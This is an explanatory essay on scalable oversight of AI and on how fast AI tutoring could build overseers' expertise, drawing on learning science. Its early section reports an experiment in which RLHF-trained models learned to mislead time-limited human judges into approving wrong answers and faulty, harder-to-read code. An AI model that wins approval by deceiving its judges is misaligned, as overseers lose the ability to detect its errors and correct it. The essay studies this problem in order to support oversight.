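# How fast AI assistance can raise the expertise of human overseers

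## What overseers must understand, and how AI is meant to help them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what an AI system produces or does, and using their judgements to train, correct or stop it. Some of these overseers are paid raters, some are engineers or safety researchers, and many are ordinary users, such as someone whom an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself) has asked for permission to delete a file. Their job gets harder as AI systems improve, because more of the work they judge is work they could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods that use AI to help overseers judge. Some of these methods work only if the overseer has time to learn enough about the work to judge it.

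Developers turned to human judgement because nobody can write a rule to score the results of most useful tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. Flaws that the raters do not notice do not lower the ratings, so training does not discourage them.

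People also judge finished systems, for instance by checking their statements for errors or deciding whether the evidence of their safety is good enough. They also approve agents' actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain that this requires the user to assess each step as an expert in the task would, foresee its side effects and keep track of a long plan, all while trying to get work done. Users who face repeated approval prompts stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which must be designed so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

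### When the judge cannot tell

Training a model on human approval makes it better at winning approval, which means getting better at the task only while the judges can tell good work from bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when they can't. The researchers used RLHF on one small model that answered questions about long passages and on another that wrote programs, and hired people to judge the output before and after. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program. After RLHF, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although barely more of the programs were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote, and the code was harder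 to read than before.

The models are old and the time limits were tight. For programming, the researchers also rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate how people check code, so the model could easily earn reward without writing correct code. But approval also rose more than correctness in question answering, where one of the rewards was based on a large, general dataset of user preferences.

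*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends this worry to research on AI safety itself. Much of that research consists of tasks with no clear success criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests shows about how an AI will behave when the stakes are real. If developers train research agents on human approval of such work, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper supports this claim with argument rather than measurement, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the mechanism on a small scale.

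Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension means nothing. They note that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, counted 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as work Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The definition does not require the human to understand that output.

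### What the proposals leave to the person

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 research plan from Google DeepMind, defines the goal of amplified oversight as human feedback that is as good as if the person understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. The person does not actually have to reach that state. For example, an AI might draft a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI finds a flaw and points to the few lines that contain it, a lawyer can quickly decide whether those lines go against what the client wanted, without reading the rest.

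This is oversight by critique, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, say assumes that judging the help is simpler than judging the work, just as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. But judging the help may still be too hard. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared CriticGPT, a critic they built for computer code, with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python. The contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review and still missed bugs that the critic caught, partly because they sometimes did not know the library (a package of ready-made code) that a program relied on. A critic can point such a reviewer to the right line, but she still has to know something about the library to confirm the complaint.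 She has good reason to check, because critics also report bugs that do not exist.

Debate uses another AI to check the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. If that holds, the debaters can follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two equally strong players play on from it and count the score at the end.

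Irving and colleagues extend the idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater names the lemma that contains the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge can then see that a conclusion follows from three premises both sides accept, even without knowing what a functor is. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they treated whether people are good enough judges as a question for experiment. Judges must reach some threshold of ability, and if people fall short of it, possible remedies include majority votes, choosing better judges and teaching people to judge. A debate judge therefore needs skill in following arguments but fairly little knowledge of the subject, provided the dispute can be narrowed to something small and explicit. The proposal is weaker when expert reasoning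 depends on concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, as it often does.

In iterated amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, and copies of the current AI answer them. The expert combines the answers, and the AI learns to produce the combined answer directly. The improved AI then helps with harder questions, and the process repeats. Someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design doesn't have to read all of it, but she has to understand how the parts of the subject relate so that she can choose the subquestions and combine the answers. The original experiments didn't test whether people can do this, because a fixed algorithm took the human's place on puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

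*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced a closely related method called recursive reward modelling. Users train helper AIs on narrow tasks and then rely on them to evaluate the work of a more capable AI. To judge a novel, for example, a user might have helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. With each round, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and takes more of the detail on trust. The user must still make sure that the list of things to check is complete, because the new AI may push any aspect that nobody assesses in any direction. Somebody still has to know what matters in a novel, even though one AI could draft the list and another could look for gaps in it.

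Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine the evidence needed to judge whether an AI is safe. That judgement draws on many results that share assumptions and methods, so the results may all be wrong together. Sound answers to small questions do not guarantee a sound overall judgement, and a broad grasp of the field seems hardest to replace when combining those answers.

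*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method whose whole purpose is to help the person learn. The AI acts like a good teacher. Over a long conversation, it keeps track of what the user knows and where the user is confused, volunteers explanations, and picks problems slightly beyond what the user can manage alone. Kim and colleagues hope this will help people keep up with AI systems that would otherwise outpace them. The method depends on the AI cooperating. For high-stakes work with a model that might deceive, they say that inspecting the model's internals may be more suitable, because an AI acting as a teacher can leave things out.

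Tests of critique and debate with human judges have given mixed results. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

### One change to unfamiliar code

AI help can raise assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. It can also raise unaided understanding, which is what the person can explain, judge or solve once the AI is no longer available. Or it can reduce what anyone has to understand. Each of these can lead to a good decision, so they are easy to confuse.

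An example flaw from McAleese and colleagues shows the difference between the two. A program is supposed to open only files in a folder called /safedir, so it checks whether a file's full address begins with "/safedir". A reviewer who knows Python but has never worked with file addresses would see nothing wrong with that line.

Suppose a critic flags the line as insecure and suggests a replacement, and the reviewer accepts both. She was right to reject the original, so her assisted performance has gone up. But she could not say why it was insecure, and without the critic she would let the same mistake through. She also depends on the critic's fix being complete. CriticGPT's replacement compares whole folder names, which shuts out a folder called /safedir-old that the original lets in. But it doesn't guard against symbolic links, which are entries inside the permitted folder that lead to files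 elsewhere, unless the program has already traced those links to their targets. CriticGPT's comment did mention links, but a reviewer who copies the fix without understanding the comment may leave files outside the folder exposed.

Suppose instead that an assistant spends an hour teaching her how a computer reads an address, why two folder names can start the same way, and what a link does, and then gives her some exercises. Today's review takes longer and ends in the same rejection. But her unaided understanding has improved, so next week she spots the flaw without help, and perhaps also a similar one in code that checks web addresses.

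Or suppose the engineers run the program in a sealed environment that holds only the files in /safedir. A mistake in the check then can't expose any other files, so the reviewer only has to know what the seal guarantees and confirm that it holds. She doesn't learn anything about file addresses. A debate could instead narrow the question to whether "/safedir-old/keys" begins with "/safedir", which anyone who can read can answer. But that answer wouldn't tell her whether the links are also a problem, and she would depend on a debater to raise that issue.

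Assisted performance is the easiest of these gains to measure, but also the easiest to misread. In her talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024), Bridgers explained that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate in the cases where the assistant is wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when one would have judged better alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that fact-checkers over-relied on an AI that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only evidence.

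People's understanding has to be tested without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that resemble a thesis defence, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it unaided to independent examiners. The team as a whole must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how the work was carried out, and have a good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. This is a usable standard for "enough" understanding, and it requires much less than full understanding.

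### Measuring what the help adds

Psychologists similarly distinguish performance, which is what a person does during practice, from learning, which is the change that persists after a delay and under different conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI and stresses that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels hard, because the learner has to recall things and correct mistakes, often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, so an AI that removes the difficulty may also reduce learning. A fair test gives people the same problems after a delay and without the AI, and includes new kinds of problems.

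Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose two groups of reviewers each average 50 points on a code review test. Each reviewer then studies for ten hours, one group with an AI tutor and the other without. A week later, with everyone working unaided, the tutored group averages 65 and the other 60, and the SD is 10. The effect size is (65 − 60) / 10, or 0.5 SD.

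If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD puts the average tutored reviewer at the 69th percentile of the untutored group. An effect of 0.2 SD corresponds to the 58th percentile, 1 SD to the 84th and 2 SD to the 98th. Fan reports one trial, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 SD, or to about the 61st percentile. In another, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 0.74 SD lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI, which puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile.

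An effect size does not measure how much longer the untutored group would need to catch up. It also depends on how varied the group is, so the same five-point difference would count as 1 SD among reviewers whose scores had an SD of 5. In the example, the untutored reviewers gained 10 points in ten hours and the tutored ones 15, so the tutor multiplied the speed of learning by 1.5. If sound judgement of this kind of code takes a gain of 40 points, and both groups keep up their pace, the untutored reviewers get there in 40 hours and the tutored ones in about 27. Real learners rarely keep up their pace, and few trials run long enough to show where they slow down. But anyone who plans to rely on human overseers most needs to know how many hours or weeks AI help saves in reaching sound judgement.

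## Why learning takes time: the theory of memory and cognitive load

How much time AI assistance can save depends on why learning takes time. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, offers one influential explanation. It holds that new information must pass through working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at a given moment, before it can enter long-term memory. Long-term memory has no known limit, but working memory is very small, and better explanations don't increase its capacity.

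### How a small memory handles large ideas

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. People who hear a list once can repeat back about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), about seven decimal digits, or about five short words drawn from a set of a thousand. Each of those words carries about three times as much information as a decimal digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven digits would manage only two or three words.

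Estimates of the number have come down since. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, points out that people inflate their scores by silently rehearsing a list or grouping its items. When experimenters prevent this, for instance by having people repeat a single word while the list appears, the limit is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but it is only four chunks to someone who spots the American acronyms FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Researchers still debate whether the limit exists because working memory has a fixed number of slots or because it resembles a fluid that spreads more thinly with each added item (Cowan, 2015, *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*). On either view, a person can't attend to many unfamiliar things at once.

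A schema is an organised piece of long-term knowledge that working memory can handle as one item, as it does a familiar acronym. Sweller (1988) argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* that schemas are the main difference between expert and novice problem solvers, a view that grew partly out of research on how chess players remember positions. To build a schema, a learner has to hold the parts in mind together and see how they relate. She then stores the combination and, with practice, can recall it without effort.

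An experiment by Sidney Smith, which Miller describes, shows the difference between understanding a method and using it automatically. Smith taught people to remember strings of binary digits by translating them into larger units, so that 101, for example, becomes 5. They studied the method for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood it. People could normally recall about seven of the translated digits, so with groups of three they should have been able to recall about 21 binary digits. They improved by less than that, because translating still took effort, and while they worked on one group they lost part of the next. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and reached about 40 binary digits. An AI tutor might have explained the method in two minutes instead of ten, but Smith's volunteers already understood it and still needed practice.

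### Six parts or one

Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a one-line change to the program that controls an office's doors. The program goes through a list of the people allowed in and removes anyone whose pass has expired. With the change, it would go through a copy of the list but still remove people from the original. A reviewer has to decide whether the change is necessary and whether it works.

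Say the list is Ana, Ben, Cleo, and Ana's and Ben's passes have expired. The program checks the first place, finds Ana and removes her. Ben moves up to first place and Cleo to second. The program then checks the second place and finds Cleo, whose pass is valid. It never checks Ben, so he can still open the doors.

A novice has to put six facts together to understand this:

1. The program keeps track of a place in the list, not of a person.
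2. After each check, it moves on by one place.
3. Removing someone closes the gap, so everyone further down moves up.
4. The new version reads the names from a copy.
5. It removes people from the original.
6. Removing someone from the original leaves the copy as it was.

The first three facts explain the bug, but she needs all six to understand the repair. She could learn any one of them in a minute or so, but no single fact would tell her why Ben can still get in. Cognitive load theorists call this element interactivity, meaning how many parts of a problem a person must hold in mind together to understand it, and six is more than most people can manage.

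Someone who has been programming for a year probably has a schema for how a program steps through a list and another for how copies work. She then has about three parts to hold in mind: the stepping, the closing gap and the copy. An experienced programmer sees one familiar mistake, changing a list while looping over it, and its usual repair. This leaves her room for questions the novice never reaches, such as whether the doors store an older list that still includes Ben. These counts are rough, and another teacher might divide the facts differently.

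### What a good explainer can take away

Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish two sources of cognitive load. Intrinsic load depends on the material and what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how a teacher presents the material and what the learner has to do while learning it. Both use the same working memory, so a confusing presentation leaves less room for the material.

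Much extraneous load comes from searching. A novice looking for the door bug alone has to compare what the program does with what it should do, try to think of a change that would narrow the difference, and keep track of her progress. Sweller argued in 1988 that this uses up the capacity she needs to build a schema, so she may solve the problem but learn little from it. A worked example removes the search by showing her the full solution step by step.

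An AI explainer can also prevent split attention. When code is at the top of the screen and its explanation is at the bottom, the reader has to hold each part in mind while searching for its match. Paas, Renkl and Sweller classify this kind of searching as extraneous load in *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design*. The explainer can avoid it by putting each comment next to the line it describes. It can also supply steps that an expert would skip, or start from what the particular reader already knows.

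Adding more explanation can reduce learning. Sweller and colleagues describe an experiment in which students learned more from a diagram of blood flow alone than from the same diagram with text that repeated it. They also advise teaching the theory behind a task before people start it, because learning the theory while doing the task will almost certainly overload them. Short instructions on how to do the next step are fine during the task. By this reasoning, an assistant that starts explaining file systems when an agent is already waiting for permission to delete something is doing so too late.

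The explainer can't remove the relations between the parts. It can draw Ana, Ben and Cleo changing places, but the reader still has to see that Ben is skipped because the gap closes and the program takes its next step. Sweller and colleagues write that intrinsic load changes only if the learner gains expertise or the material changes.

One way to ease the problem is to study the separate parts of complex material before studying the whole. In experiments by Pollock and colleagues, which the 2019 review describes, learners who did this learned more than those who studied the whole twice. They had already stored the parts, so on the second pass they only had to work out how the parts fitted together. A good AI tutor could plan such a sequence for each reader, but the reader would still need both passes.

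A team can also divide the cognitive load. Kirschner and colleagues found that groups learned more efficiently than individuals from high-load tasks but less efficiently from easy ones, where the effort of coordinating outweighed the benefit. Dividing the load suits oversight in which the team as a whole has to understand the work, as in the audits Bodkin and colleagues propose, though each member then understands only part of it.

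Overseers might not have to learn each subject if they could learn to judge well in general. Irving and colleagues listed teaching people to judge among the possible remedies if debate judges fall short. Sweller and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of training because they find little evidence, from about a century of attempts, that teaching general thinking skills improves performance in unrelated subjects. If they are right, learning to find flaws in computer code will do little to help someone judge a biology experiment.

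### When help stops helping

Sweller and colleagues call the evidence for worked examples very strong, but they don't give an average effect size. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies of almost 6,000 people to estimate the effect of strong instructional support in general, which includes worked examples. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain blog post for teachers, people who knew little about the subject scored 0.505 SD higher if they got a lot of support than if they got little. Among people who already knew a lot, strong support lowered scores by 0.428 SD.

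Cognitive load theory explains this effect, called expertise reversal, by the extra work that unneeded help creates. For example, an experienced programmer who reads all six facts about the door list has to match each one to something she already knows. The blog post also mentions a different explanation, that close guidance takes away knowledgeable learners' sense of autonomy and therefore their motivation.

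Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a particular kind of task, not professional standing. A senior engineer is a novice with a library she first opened this morning, but by the afternoon she may know its basics well enough that the explanations she needed earlier slow her down. An AI teacher of the kind Kim and colleagues propose would have to notice this change as it happened, because continuing to explain the basics might do more harm than saying nothing.

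Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, pointed out that researchers had never tested the effect by creating the expertise within the experiment. Earlier studies had compared people who already differed in what they knew. Such people may well differ in other ways too, and pooling the studies doesn't fix this weakness.

Even beginners may learn too little from a worked example because they skim it. One remedy is to leave part of the solution blank. Van Merriënboer and Krammer suggested this for programming courses in 1987, since a student can't complete a partly written program without understanding the code already there. Teachers then leave out more as the student improves. An AI agent could do something similar by explaining the door bug and letting the reviewer write the fix.

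Reviewers also see a lot of work that is wrong, and they can learn from it. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that people learn more from flawed examples when they get an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. A critic that only marks a line as faulty therefore teaches reviewers less than it could.

### Forgetting and the calendar

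Once a reviewer has understood the door bug, she starts to forget it. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) measured how much the timing of study affects what people remember. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until each person had recalled every fact once. Everyone then did the same amount of review in a second session, between three minutes and 105 days later, and took a final test up to 350 days after that.

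| Time from second session to test | Best gap tested | Estimated best gap | Extra recall compared with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

On average, the best gap between sessions raised recall by 64% compared with two back-to-back sessions. Waiting too long between sessions reduced recall much less than not waiting long enough.

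The best gap depends on when the test is because a longer gap has two opposite effects. Cepeda and colleagues fitted their results with the curve recall = A(bt + 1)^(−R), where t is the number of days until the test, b sets the time scale, A is the share of facts people can recall right after the second session, and R is how fast they then forget. As the gap grows, A falls from 100% towards 76%. But R also falls until the gap reaches about a month, then slowly rises. A short gap is better for a test the next day because the loss in A matters more, while a longer gap is better for a test a year later because slower forgetting matters more.

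An overseer who has to judge a single system this afternoon can cram. She will forget most of what she learns, but only after she has made the decision. If she is going to judge similar work all year, she should return to the material after three or four weeks. This needn't add any hours of study, but it does spread them over weeks. An AI tutor can schedule the second session but can't move it earlier without losing the benefit. Her supervisors also shouldn't trust a test at the end of the first day, because Cepeda and colleagues warn that squeezing study into a short period produces misleadingly high scores that don't last.

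Answering trivia questions with one word is very different from understanding a program, but Sweller and colleagues report that Chen and co-workers also found a benefit from spacing in mathematics. The students had less working memory capacity after studying without breaks, which suggests that hard thinking temporarily uses it up. If so, an overseer learns less in her eighth hour of study in a day than in her first, however good the tutor is.

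Spacing is an example of what the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable. Another is having to recall an answer before seeing it, the kind of effort that Fan worries an AI may take away.

Making practice harder seems to contradict the advice to spare novices the search for a solution. Sweller and colleagues reconcile the two through element interactivity, the degree to which the parts of the material depend on one another. In other experiments by Chen and colleagues, students learning to solve mathematical problems with many interacting parts did better when they studied worked solutions, while students learning definitions did better when they had to produce the answers themselves.

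Similarly, varied practice problems helped students who were studying worked examples, but not students who were already busy solving each problem from scratch. Difficulty is therefore useful when working memory has room for it. A tutor should explain the door bug fully the first time and then, a week or more later, give the reviewer a similar bug to find by herself.

### Disputes over measurement and prediction

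Researchers cannot observe cognitive load directly, so they usually ask learners to rate their mental effort, often on a nine-point scale. A single rating at the end of a session is higher than the average of ratings taken after each task. These ratings also combine intrinsic and extraneous load, although the theory's advice depends on telling them apart. Physical signs have problems too. In one study, learners' pupils widened as load increased, but only in young adults.

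Sweller and colleagues discuss all of these problems. They reply that the rating scale has proved as valid and reliable as physical measures and picks up smaller differences. They point to a newer ten-item questionnaire that seems to separate the two kinds of load, though they say it needs more testing.

A more serious worry is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. In many of the early experiments, researchers didn't compare the cognitive load of the two lessons. They used the theory to design a lesson, and if students learned more from it, they counted that as support for the theory. If the students had learned less, the researchers could have said that the students already knew too much to need the help, or that the examples split their attention.

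The theory has also changed when results contradicted it. In 1998, Sweller and his co-authors described a third kind of load, germane load, which comes from the work of learning itself. They assumed that it filled any working memory freed by a better presentation, so total load would stay the same. But many studies found that total load fell. They now treat germane load as the share of working memory that goes to the material, rather than as a separate load. After Chen's results, they also gave up the assumption that each person's working memory has a fixed capacity.

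Sweller and colleagues, who defend the theory, suggest that effects such as expertise reversal may be a sign that it is maturing, because it now specifies when its simpler predictions should fail. This is a fair defense of the theory's teaching advice. Researchers can test what learners already know and predict who will benefit from worked examples. Those predictions could turn out wrong, but the results that Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled go in the predicted direction. However, such a test only compares two lessons and would give the same result if the real cause were motivation, so the advice is better supported than the theory's explanation of why it works.

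### Why the theory gives no number of hours

The theory predicts that a new overseer will learn faster from worked examples than from struggling alone, and faster still if the explanation is next to the code and she learns the separate parts first. This advantage will shrink as she learns and may become a disadvantage. Many interacting parts will take longer to learn than the same number of unrelated facts, and she will gradually forget what she learns in one sitting unless she returns to it.

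Each of these predictions compares two ways of learning. Estimating the hours required would also take knowing how many schemas a task requires and how long each takes to build. Researchers often suppose that expertise in a complex field takes tens of thousands of schemas. If the number is 20,000 and each takes one minute, the total is about 330 hours. At ten minutes each, it is about 3,300. The theory doesn't establish which figure is closer, or how many of those schemas someone could do without if she only has to judge the work. The parts also have no fixed size because, as the door example showed, what counts as one part depends on the person.

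How much someone has already learned also doesn't tell us how fast she will learn the rest. If schemas free up working memory, people who know more should gain more from the same lesson. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* by pooling 8,776 effect sizes. What people knew before a lesson predicted what they knew afterwards quite well (a correlation of 0.534), but it hardly predicted how much they gained (−0.059), and the results varied widely between studies. Prior knowledge apparently helps learning in some ways and hinders it in others. An estimate in hours has to come from records of how long people took to learn.

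## What records of practice and studies of experts show about speed

Educational software records every answer a student gives, so researchers can count how much practice people need before they get something right. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed 27 sets of these records, with 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 learners. The learners studied mathematics, science or languages at levels from late primary school to university. Most had heard a lecture or read a text on the topic before they started to practise.

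Koedinger and colleagues divided each course into knowledge components, small skills or facts that a student can practise separately. It isn't obvious where one component ends and the next begins. A student can solve 2 × 8 − 30 by working left to right, but to solve 30 − 2 × 8 she has to know that multiplication comes first. If that is a separate skill, practice on the first problem won't teach it. Researchers choose a division by checking which one best predicts students' answers, and Koedinger and colleagues used only datasets in which a fine division predicted them better than treating the subject as one general ability.

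### Seven attempts per component

Their model works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. On this scale 50% is 0 and 80% is about 1.39. Going from 95% to 98% counts as much as going from 65% to 83%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. For student i and component k, the model is:

log-odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

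T is the number of times the student has already tried that component. The first bracket is her starting level, which is the sum of the average for the whole dataset (θ), how far she is above or below it (θᵢ) and how easy the component is (βₖ). The second bracket is the learning rate, or how much each attempt adds, and has the same three parts. Predicted progress is therefore a straight line, and two students who learn equally fast have parallel lines even if one starts far ahead.

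The typical student started at 65% correct and gained 0.09 log-odds per attempt, or about two percentage points at first. Koedinger and colleagues counted 80% correct as mastery and found that it took about seven attempts. The log-odds of 80% and 65% are 1.39 and 0.62, so the rounded figures give (1.39 − 0.62) / 0.09, or about 8.5 attempts. This differs from the reported figure because the researchers did the division separately for each of the 27 datasets and reported the median, 7.24, which needn't equal the ratio of the medians. The mean was 12.27, so some courses took far more practice than the typical one.

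A reviewer who is wrong about one change in five offers little protection. If the linear trend continued, she would need about 26 attempts per component to reach 95% accuracy.

These students already had help from software that told them immediately whether they were right, gave hints on request and showed them a correct answer if they needed one. An AI tutor that offers only the same help would leave the figure at about seven.

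Students started at very different levels but improved at surprisingly similar rates. Each student in this table is at the 25th or 75th percentile for either starting level or rate of improvement, and average for the other.

| | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach 80%, by starting knowledge | 13 | 4 |
| Attempts to reach 80%, by learning rate | 8 | 7 |

Learning rates varied about seven times as much between the components being learned as between students. Koedinger and colleagues had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what they did differently. They concluded instead that students start at different levels because some have had more chances to practise, and that with good conditions and enough practice anyone can learn anything they want. If so, an organisation that needs expert overseers soon should choose people for what they already know, and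 shouldn't expect bright recruits to manage without the practice.

### Are there fast learners?

Others have replicated the finding with the same model. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, applied the model to over 15,000 students learning six mathematics topics with an intelligent tutoring system. This software follows a learner's steps, models what the learner knows and adapts its help. All three researchers work for the company that makes the system. They again found only small differences in learning rate between students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which covers more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course, reports the same pattern at two-year colleges.

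But the average rates in the six mathematics topics ran from 0.16 to 0.48, well above 0.09. A student who starts at 65% and learns at those rates reaches 80% in two to five attempts, so seven attempts is not a constant of human learning. Simpson and colleagues also had trouble estimating the average starting level, and they advise against accepting the model's estimates without further evaluation.

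In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects that the model starts measuring learning too late. Skycak gives the example of two students who have just had the same lesson. One has nearly understood it, starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four problems. The other starts at 55% and needs 13 problems to reach 80%. Most people would say the first student learned faster, but the model gives them almost the same learning rate, because the first student's log-odds rose by 0.29 over about 3.5 attempts, or 0.08 per attempt, and the second's rose by 1.19 over 13, or 0.09. The model treats whatever the first student learned from the lesson as prior knowledge.

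This is a gap in the argument, because the records don't show what each student knew before the lecture. Skycak's evidence for fast learners is weaker. He taught calculus to one boy through weekly conversations and about 400 problems, and the boy got the top mark in a national exam. Five pupils in Skycak's accelerated class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. However, Skycak had already talked about mathematics with the boy for an hour a week for three years, and Koedinger and colleagues think this kind of earlier opportunity explains such cases. They suggest counting students' relevant experience before a course to see whether it accounts for the differences at the start.

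*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem. The model fits a straight line to each student's attempts at a component, whether the student made a handful or several hundred. If progress slows with practice, a line through three hundred attempts will be flatter than a line through the first ten, even for the same person. Long sequences of attempts also carry a lot of weight. In one dataset, 16% of the sequences supplied 80% of the answers.

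When the researchers kept only the first ten attempts at each component, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets. The typical average learning rate also rose, from 0.088 to 0.126. Estimates of how much students differed at the start hardly changed.

The relative gap between learners grew by less than 118%, because everyone now seemed to learn faster. Rough arithmetic with the median values suggests that someone one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.8 times as fast as someone one standard deviation below it on the full records, and about 2.5 times as fast with the cap. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the capped estimate is the true one, and they regard how much people differ as an open question.

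The change in the average matters as much for anyone planning to train overseers. At 0.126 per attempt, going from 65% to 80% takes about six attempts, close to the original figure. But in all nine datasets where the researchers could fit long and short sequences separately, progress was slower in the long ones, and in some cases close to zero. This is partly because tutoring software moves successful students on, so those still practising after ten attempts are often stuck. Even so, 26 attempts looks like an optimistic estimate for reaching 95%.

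### Why progress slows down

Psychologists knew about this slowing long before there was educational software. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, describe it as the power law of practice, which holds that performance improves as a power function of the number of times a person has done a task. Most of the evidence concerns how quickly people respond, not how often they are right. The usual form is

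response time = α + βN^(−r)

where N is the number of trials, α is the best time the person will ever reach, β is the time that practice can remove and r is the learning rate. If r is 0.5, half of the removable time is gone by the 4th trial, three quarters by the 16th and seven eighths by the 64th. Each halving takes four times as much total practice as the one before.

The main alternative is an exponential curve, α + βe^(−rN). Each trial removes the same proportion of the remaining gap between the learner's performance and her best, so if halving the gap takes ten trials, halving it again takes another ten. A learner on this curve gets close to her best much sooner.

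In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom compared power and exponential curves on 15 experiments, and the power curve fitted better in every one. But they had averaged each experiment's results across people. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each person's results separately in 2000, the exponential curve fitted better for most people. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain that averaging can produce a power curve that no individual follows, because everyone contributes to the early improvement but only slow learners contribute to the later improvement.

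*Power laws of learning and forgetting* gives a mathematical proof. Suppose that each person's error rate after study time t is e^(−μt), where μ is that person's learning rate, and that rates are spread across people with density e^(−μ), so that slow learners are common and very fast ones rare. The average error rate is then

∫ e^(−μt) e^(−μ) dμ = 1 / (1 + t)

with μ running from zero to infinity. Every learner follows an exponential curve, but the average is a power function. Other common ways of spreading the rates give the same kind of result, at least once some time has passed.

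The same thing happens when one person learns many things of unequal difficulty. An overseer new to a field will pick up the easy components in days. Her overall score will then flatten while she works on the hard ones, even if she learns each of them at a steady pace. A tutor that tracks which components she still gets wrong can save her a lot of time at this stage by leaving out the rest.

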